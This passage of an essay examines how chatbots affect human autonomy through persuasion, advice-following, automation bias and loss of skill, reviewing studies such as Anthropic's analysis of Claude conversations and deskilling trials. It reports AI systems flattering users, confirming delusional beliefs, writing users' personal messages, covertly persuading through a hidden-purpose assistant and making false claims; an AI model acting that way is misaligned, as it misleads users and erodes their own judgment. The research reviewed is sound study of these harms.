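However, the sceptics' argument is mainly about content that still needs an audience. Writing assistants and feeds already have one, because people use them for other reasons. Their owners also face less competition than a campaign does, since no rival can insert suggestions into the same email. And if opposing campaigns depend on the same company's model, the company can decide which positions they can use it to argue for.

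A small effect could decide a close election like that of 2016, when about 78,000 of 13.9 million votes decided the result in three states. If one chatbot had reached all those voters and moved one in a hundred from one candidate to the other, 139,000 people would have switched, changing the margin by 278,000. No chatbot reaches everyone, and presidential votes are harder to change than opinions on basic income. Nobody has shown AI deciding an election, as the sceptics say, but experiments on a few thousand people are too small to rule out an effect of this size.

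### Being moved by facts

Chatbots change opinions most effectively by giving people facts, as a good teacher does. If a man opposes a new tram line but changes his mind after a chatbot tells him how much it would cost and how many people would use it, he seems more autonomous than before, because he now has better reasons for his opinion.

The facts are often wrong, though, and people can't tell. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. False claims left people feeling they had learned something, just as true ones did. So the man with the tram line may wrongly believe he is better informed because he has heard more claims.

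Even if every claim is true, the number of claims matters. A typical conversation with an unrestricted model contained about 37, and the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. There are three possible reasons. Each claim may strengthen the case a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration a particular person cares about, or people may simply take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. If either of the first two explanations is right, the man is responding to reasons, and it's hard to see what he has lost. If the third is right, he is responding to the length of the list, and a chatbot could have produced an equally long one against the tram.

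The available data don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the list in writing, with a day to check it and a list from the other side, and measuring how much of the change remains. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democracy depends on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions. Thirty-seven true claims for one side don't meet that standard unless people also hear from other sides, as a jury hears both lawyers.

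A man who asks a chatbot to make the best case for the tram knows the answer will be one-sided, and he can ask for the case against it next. The participants in the stealth experiment thought they were asking for help with their budgets, so they could not have known that they needed to ask for the other side. The same true sentence about basic income therefore threatens autonomy more when it comes from an assistant that hides its purpose, even if it changes fewer minds.

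### A verdict by the six tests

People who fear AI persuasion worry that it makes opinions less authentic. There is good evidence that conversations with chatbots can change opinions, and the number of claims the chatbot makes matters most. In paid conversations, chatbots move opinions by about ten points, sometimes more than skilled humans do. Such conversations probably reach few people, because few seek them out, and most of the effect disappears within months, though an election held in the meantime can't be repeated. There is little evidence on whether people endorse the changes in their opinions, apart from the finding that writers kept their new opinions after learning that their AI assistant was biased.

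Studies have shown that a conversation with a chatbot, or a biased writing assistant, can change what people say they think. That alone is not a loss of autonomy, as the tram line example illustrates. Biased assistants and feeds could plausibly be shifting the opinions of whole populations slightly without their knowledge. No one has measured this, although the experiment on X comes close for one platform. The claims that AI persuasion has decided a national election, or that a company could make most of its users believe whatever it likes, are still speculative.

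## Following AI advice and handing over decisions

The woman who asks her chatbot about everything defers to it, meaning that she adopts its judgment or decision in place of her own. She may never hear an argument for its answers, since someone who has already decided to do whatever a chatbot recommends doesn't need persuading.

Deference is often sensible. People follow maps, take the tablets their doctor prescribes and let an accountant fill in their tax return, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy. It is harder to say when deferring becomes giving up one's judgment.

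### Maps, doctors and chatbots

A hiker who follows a map has good reason to trust it, because surveyors measured the land and many people have walked the paths since. She can check it against a church tower or a stream as she goes. The map only shows where the paths lead, so she still decides which hill to climb.

A patient can check much less. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that a doctor controls both which medicines a patient can get and much of what she understands about her own health. Her trust in the doctor is still reasonable, since doctors train for years and can lose their licence, and she can ask for a second opinion. But it should extend only to medical facts. A surgeon can tell a singer that an operation has a 5% chance of damaging her voice, but whether to take that chance depends on how much singing matters to her.

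The woman with the job can ask a chatbot how much notice she has to give and then check the answer in her contract. If she asks whether free time is worth more to her than her salary, the chatbot isn't qualified to decide, however accurate its past answers were. Many questions mix facts and values. Whether her manager treats her unfairly, for example, depends partly on what the manager did, and the chatbot has only her account of that.

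People can also learn about their values from others. A friend might tell someone that she only sounds happy when she talks about training new colleagues, and she might check this against her own experience and realise it is true. She surrenders her judgment if she relies on a source that she has no good reason to trust and never checks, or if she lets a source decide what matters to her.

Chatbots get a great many facts right, which is a reason to trust them. But in the experiments with debaters, people couldn't tell when a chatbot's claims were false. A company can also replace a model overnight, so trust that was justified last month may not be justified now.

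### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs that users had surrendered their judgment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deference counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of these.

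Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species, which would distort his view of reality. It might not mislead him about the facts but pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature, which would distort his value judgment. Or he might understand the facts and care about the forest, but lack time and ask the chatbot to write his comment to the authorities. If the comment didn't express his position, his action would be distorted.

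A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values or what she does after closing the app. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and one who hands over many decisions in different areas of life counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

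| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

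In the most common pattern of action distortion, Claude wrote complete scripts. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and received finished messages with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. In the value judgment category, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one person's account, and users rarely pushed back.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation mild would meet it whenever the human chose none, mild or moderate. Estimates for rare categories are also sensitive to small error rates. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 6,000 harmless conversations as severe for action distortion, those errors alone would account for the whole figure in the table.

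### Sycophancy

Reality distortion in the study came most often from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In severe cases, users described plots against them or a divine mission, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude made things up outright much less often.

Sycophancy comes partly from training on people's ratings. Developers train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, then reward the chatbot for replies that this model scores highly, so agreeing with the user can earn a good score.

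A study in *Science* tested how agreeable AI advice affects people who want help with a conflict. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers first gave 11 leading models questions that included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault in a quarrel. The models often sided with the user, even when the user described something harmful or illegal. Stanford University (2026) reports that people who received agreeable advice became surer that they were right and less empathetic, and still preferred the agreeable AI.

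Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference among Claude's users, who can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Users who seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that wasn't really theirs gave a smaller share of thumbs up than average, often because they regretted it. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave good ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

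A company that trained a chatbot directly on these ratings would therefore risk rewarding the conversations that worry Sharma and colleagues. They also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies in training, using 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over. The model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies, so it wasn't making the problem much worse or solving it.

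Less flattery would help with only part of this problem. Anthropic notes that the users in these conversations were mostly not passive. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and Claude answered. An honest chatbot that gave each of them a blunt, well-reasoned verdict would still be making the decision for them.

### A rise with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

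The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the chatbot may have made fewer ordinary mistakes. If people click thumbs down less often over broken code, a larger share of the remaining ratings will concern personal conversations, even if those conversations haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and the trend is only weak evidence that people are surrendering more of their judgment.

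### From potential to actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in one in 1,300 conversations with Claude, which Futurism reported as the share that "led to reality distortion". The study's rates of actual distortion are lower and are based on what users wrote, such as "you've opened my eyes" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Actual distortion of reality occurred in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of action in 0.018%. The study found no actual distortion of values in the December sample.

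This is about one for every ten conversations that had moderate or severe potential in the case of beliefs, and one for every fifty in the case of actions. The true shares could be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true, and neither Opus nor the researchers could check the facts of her life.

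Anthropic was also studying its own product and using its own models to judge the conversations, which outsiders can't read, so readers have to take the figures largely on trust. The company does deserve some credit for publishing an unflattering trend and its prompts for the analysis, which rivals could use to examine their own chatbots.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design studies of its data. One group, a Stanford laboratory, found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, privacy, misuse and confidential information. The outside design and limited review made the study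 more independent, but its measurements were not fully independent because the researchers saw only categories and percentages that Claude had produced.

### People who ask an oracle

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions people ask chatbots. It says a user treats a chatbot as an oracle if she asks it for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal matter, and contrasts this with questions that leave the judgment to her. The table applies the paper's categories to the woman with the job.

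| Task | Asking an oracle | Keeping the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Does my manager dislike me?" | "What might explain how my manager behaves?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Would it be selfish to leave?" | "How might different people see my leaving?" |
| Choosing | "Should I quit?" | "What are my options?" |
| Writing something personal | "Write to my sister that I've quit." | "Make this message to my sister shorter." |

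A language model sorted messages from three sources into these categories. WildChat, a public collection, supplied about 60,000 prompts from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace supplied about 8,500 from 2026. The third source was the chat histories of 52 Americans, who ran them through a tool that sent the researchers only labels and totals. These histories contained 140,834 messages, some from as early as December 2022.

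In both public collections, more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong were of the oracle type. Requests for help with choosing or writing were split roughly evenly. This partly reflects how people talk. Someone who receives a curt text from a friend rarely asks for "several possible interpretations" and instead asks whether the friend is angry. She may then treat the answer as one opinion among several, so the wording of her question doesn't show how much weight she gives the reply.

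People increasingly consult chatbots as oracles by some measures but not by others. Among the donors' personal questions, the odds that a given person's question was of the oracle type rose by about 40% a year. Someone for whom 50% of personal questions were of this type would be at 58% a year later. As a share of everything the donors typed, oracle questions stayed flat, partly because people asked for fewer ghostwritten personal messages. But the donors also sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle questions grew quickly. In WildChat, the overall share did not change significantly.

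Before seeing their results, the donors named the ways they used AI most, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent one. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Another asked whether they were giving their own autonomy to ChatGPT. Afterwards, 19 said they wanted to use AI less as an oracle. Twenty-five said their use of AI in general was about right, and 23 said it was more than they would like.

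This is close to the experiment that Christman's account suggests. But the tool labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want a high score on the first. The donors had also volunteered to upload their private chats for a study. And Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether any of the 19 changed their habits.

In another of their experiments, 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. The partner was always a language model. People sent oracle messages more often when they thought they were talking to an AI (20% of messages, against 11%). The model labelled as human also had different instructions, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But it would make sense if people were more embarrassed to ask a stranger to make decisions for them than to ask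 a machine.

### Whether people follow the advice and benefit from it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens after a conversation with AI. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

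Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed advice even when a language model rated it as high-stakes.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice from AI had no lasting benefit for wellbeing over a casual chat. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The trial involved a single conversation and a filter that removed potentially harmful replies, so it can't show what months of advice would do.

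It also doesn't show that three-quarters of people obey chatbots. The participants reported on their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. No comparison group received advice from a friend or a counsellor. People can also follow advice without handing over a decision, as when a man who has meant to see a physiotherapist since spring finally books an appointment after the chat.

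*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured choices and found less compliance. In the study, 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received an AI's recommendation. Those who started far from the recommendation mostly ended far from it, and adding the AI's reasons made no detectable difference. Savings may be a special case, but the lower compliance here is a good reason not to treat 75% as a general rate.

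Advice from AI can also make people defer less to others. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, found that patients with access to a chatbot were less inclined to comply with medical advice. They may have begun to think for themselves, or they may have deferred to the chatbot instead. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had asked chatbots for advice for a week were more comfortable turning to a chatbot than to friends or experts. With two of the three versions of the chatbot, they had also become less comfortable asking people. If that lasts, they may lose one of the best ways to check a chatbot's advice, which is to ask someone who knows them.

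### Scoring models on how they treat a user's decisions

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well chatbots support users' agency. They tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model graded the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

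In the test on important decisions, the user asks the chatbot to make a major choice, says she will act on the answer and gives a reason, such as stress, why she can't decide herself. The average score was 39%. Anthropic's models scored 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

Models that did well on one test didn't always do well on another. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting users' values. That test gave users odd values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and measured whether the model went along with them or steered the user towards the conventional choice. Scores also changed abruptly between versions. One version of Claude 3.5 scored 94% on keeping social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%.

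Each test was one message and one reply, whereas the worst cases in Anthropic's data developed over dozens of exchanges. That may be why Anthropic's models could do best in the tests at leaving decisions to users and still write someone's love letters for weeks. The models tested are also more than a year old.

A deeper problem is the benchmark's assumption that a chatbot supports agency by holding back. A woman who has weighed a decision for months may want a clear recommendation to argue with, and a chatbot that only answers her questions with more questions could be useless or even paternalistic. Human graders often disagreed with one another about the replies. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users would reasonably prefer a lower-scoring model and warn developers against training for a high score.

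### Automation bias

People who use AI at work can hand it decisions about others. An official or doctor with automation bias relies too much on automated output and discounts evidence against it. She may accept a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review labels that an AI had suggested for data. The experiment varied how good the first few suggestions were, whether accurate work earned extra money, and whether people who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to correct it. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

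Many offices unintentionally create the same incentive. If an official can approve the software's refusal with one click but has to write half a page to overturn it, she will probably overturn fewer refusals, even if she is conscientious and nobody has told her to trust the software.

The bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. But experts can show the bias too. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated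 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

### Approving a ranked list

Even a person with no automation bias may decide very little if software has narrowed the options first. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a program ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications and invites five people. She may ignore the order of those 20 and reject the applicant ranked first, but the program has still ruled out the other 380 people, whose applications nobody read.

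If the ranking is unrelated to what the recruiter values, each of the five people she would like best has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching her, so on average she will meet one of them in every four searches. If the ranking is good, she will meet most of them, which is why companies buy such programs. But she can't tell from the list which kind of ranking she has, because 20 decent applications look much the same either way.

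The woman who resigned might be ranked 140th because of the gap in her CV, and the employer could still truthfully tell her that a human made the final decision. The employer could give the recruiter real influence by letting her set the criteria, or by mixing in some lower-ranked applications without showing their rank. If the recruiter liked those just as much, the ranking would be of little use.

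### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding on public benefits. Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, and for most such uses they apply only from December 2027.

The people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular case, and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under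 Article 26, the organisation that uses a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements are sensible, and they address the case of the official who lacks the authority to say no. But knowing about a bias may do little to reduce it, just as warnings did little to protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. The two articles set no minimum time for each case and don't require anyone to look at the 380 applications the program ranked too low. An employer could satisfy much of Article 14 by employing a well-trained recruiter who is free to overrule the program's list, even if that list leaves out the people she would have chosen.

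The article also protects the applicant more than the woman asking for advice. A general chatbot that tells her to resign is not normally a high-risk system, and she is the only person overseeing the conversation.

### How the six tests come out

People who follow AI advice could lose the habit of judging for themselves, and may sometimes act in ways that don't express their own values. The mechanism is fairly clear. They ask for a verdict, a chatbot trained to please supplies one, and many report acting on it. The size of the effect is uncertain because hardly anyone has compared chatbots with the friends, magazines and horoscopes people would otherwise consult. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Nobody knows how long the effects last. People like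 these conversations at the time, but some regret them after acting on the advice or seeing their own record.

Researchers have demonstrated that some people let chatbots make personal decisions and later regret it, and that reviewers of automated suggestions accept errors they could have caught. Chatbots are plausibly weakening the judgment of a large share of their users, but no one has measured this. The claim that most users have already surrendered their judgment is speculative. The finding that people usually direct Claude and adapt its work counts against it.

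## Loss of skill through reliance on AI

The woman who asks her chatbot about everything may like its answers and still become worse at working things out herself. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for giving a mental task to a tool or another person and so spending less effort on it. Some offloading, such as writing a shopping list, worries nobody. The fear about AI is that offloading leads to deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a tool does the work.

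### Which skills matter for autonomy

For centuries, sailors found their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Most sailors today rely on GPS and couldn't do this, but they don't seem less autonomous. They still decide where to go, they get there more reliably, and if one receiver breaks they can switch on another.

Celestial navigation helps a sailor carry out a plan she has already made, but she needs to weigh evidence to make the plan and to decide which tools to trust. Even if she has never used a sextant, she can notice that her GPS shows her boat on land. Someone who can no longer weigh evidence may not notice that her chatbot's advice is bad, so she may not realise that she has lost the skill.

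The line between mechanical skills and reasoning isn't sharp. Many people work out their conclusions while writing an essay, rather than just reporting them. A tool that takes over a seemingly mechanical task may also take away practice in reasoning.

One objection to this argument is that nobody knows which skills people will need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon similarly argues that doctors who get used to AI may do worse than they did before they had it if a cyberattack suddenly takes it away.

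Optimists reply that people have had such fears before. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* notes that "writing didn't compromise memory" and that calculators didn't destroy mathematics. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people today can recite a long epic from memory, and we may be untroubled by this only because we have never known anything else.

Still, nobody can keep every skill, since practising one takes time from another. It seems sensible to ask how bad it would be to lack a skill, how likely the tool is to fail, and how long relearning would take. A navy can teach officers to use a sextant again fairly quickly, but an adult who never learned to judge an argument might need years to learn. Uncertainty about the future is therefore a good reason to protect basic abilities such as reading, reasoning and checking claims, but a weaker reason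 to protect other skills.

### Three things people confuse

An accountant whose spreadsheet program crashes will work more slowly that afternoon. This shows that the program is useful, not that she has become worse at arithmetic. To show that she has lost a skill, researchers would have to compare her unaided work now with her unaided work before she had the program. A trainee who has used the program since his first day has no earlier skill to lose, but the program may have kept him from acquiring one. To find out, researchers would have to compare him with trainees who learned without it.

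People can also keep an ability but get out of the habit of using it. A driver who has relied on a parking sensor for months may forget to look over her shoulder in a borrowed car without one, then remember again after a day or two. In a single test, this looks the same as a lost skill.

AI companies have a lot of data on how people work with their systems, but it mostly shows people using skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire new skills, but not at the scale at which people use AI. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is widely eroding learning.

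### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

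The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is a relative fall of about 21%, so calling it "a 6% drop" is misleading.

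Something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had just changed their habits.

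The patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

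On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before the software arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the software to make up for it. They may have looked less carefully even with its help, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would also have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

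### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the trial counted those in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is less well tested than the adenoma rate. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

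The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the chance of finding a polyp was about the same as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

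Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill.

However, the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

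Pedersen and colleagues discuss a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided work, but the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, seems about right in classing the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

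When a doctor overlooks a polyp, the direct risk is to her patient, not to her control over her own life. The case matters for autonomy because it may result from people no longer looking when they expect software to look for them, a tendency closely related to automation bias. If they then become worse at spotting things unaided, they also become worse at catching the software's mistakes.

### Mathematics with and without safeguards

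Experiments with learners test whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran one at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with their notes and textbook. Another could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. A third had a version of GPT-4 with safeguards, which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints without revealing the answer.

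KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and students with a tutor version solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well. Someone looking only at the practice results would have thought the students without AI were learning least.

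The safeguards prevented most of the harm, but students who had them learned no more from the practice problems, despite getting more than twice as many right. Students who used the chatbot as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch" learned less from these sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The trial doesn't show that the chatbot damaged anyone's existing ability.

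### Programmers and a new library

The closest equivalent for adults at work is Shen and Tamkin's experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

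The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The widely reported "17%" is therefore a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms, whereas the 17% in the Turkish trial is a relative difference. The gap may be slightly smaller, since the paper also gives it as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

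The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin argue that remembering a library's exact commands will become less important, but that people who supervise AI will still need to read the code it writes, find its faults and understand its design.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

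| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
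| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions protects learning. The quiz also followed within minutes. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to let the assistant do the work.

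Newer tools might make the gap larger. Shen and Tamkin note that some people spent minutes thinking about what to ask the AI, which may have helped them learn, and that an AI agent requires less of this thinking. It was also hard to find people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

### What 52 studies add

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research on generative AI in education for a Stanford University project in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in the project's collection, only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Many of the others describe how people use AI or summarise earlier work, so they can't show whether AI caused anyone to learn less. The review relies mostly on preprints, and a language model did the first round of sorting, so it may have missed some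 good studies.

Walker and colleagues found that students seem to benefit more from having AI explain unfamiliar material than from having it do their assignments, though neither reliably makes them learn more. One of the studies they review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, found signs of harm outside the laboratory. After ChatGPT appeared, students on a mathematics platform spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the easily pasted problems relative to those with graphs. This suggests that some students had skipped the practice, although nobody observed this directly.

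Most of the new studies took place at universities, and follow-up tests usually came within a week. The review therefore can't show whether AI makes a child better or worse at reasoning over several years.

Computer scientists have paid little attention to loss of skill. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found no work on deskilling. They suggest that loss of skill is harder to detect than a violent image, for example, and that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. Their keyword search could have missed papers that use other words, and the main experiments on learning appeared outside those conferences.

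### Three much-cited studies

Newspaper articles about AI and the mind often rely on three studies from 2025. In one, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking and to offload more of their thinking. The survey can't show whether the heavy use or the weaker critical thinking came first, and people who dislike hard thinking have good reason to use AI more. It also relied heavily on self-reports.

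Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers to describe times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. This is useful evidence about how people experience their work, and it fits what researchers know about automation bias. But putting less effort into a task is cognitive offloading, and it doesn't establish that anyone became less able to do the task alone. Shen and Tamkin similarly warn that this survey and another may not capture the effects of AI itself.

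Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written. The experiment has an advantage over the surveys because the researchers decided who used which tool.

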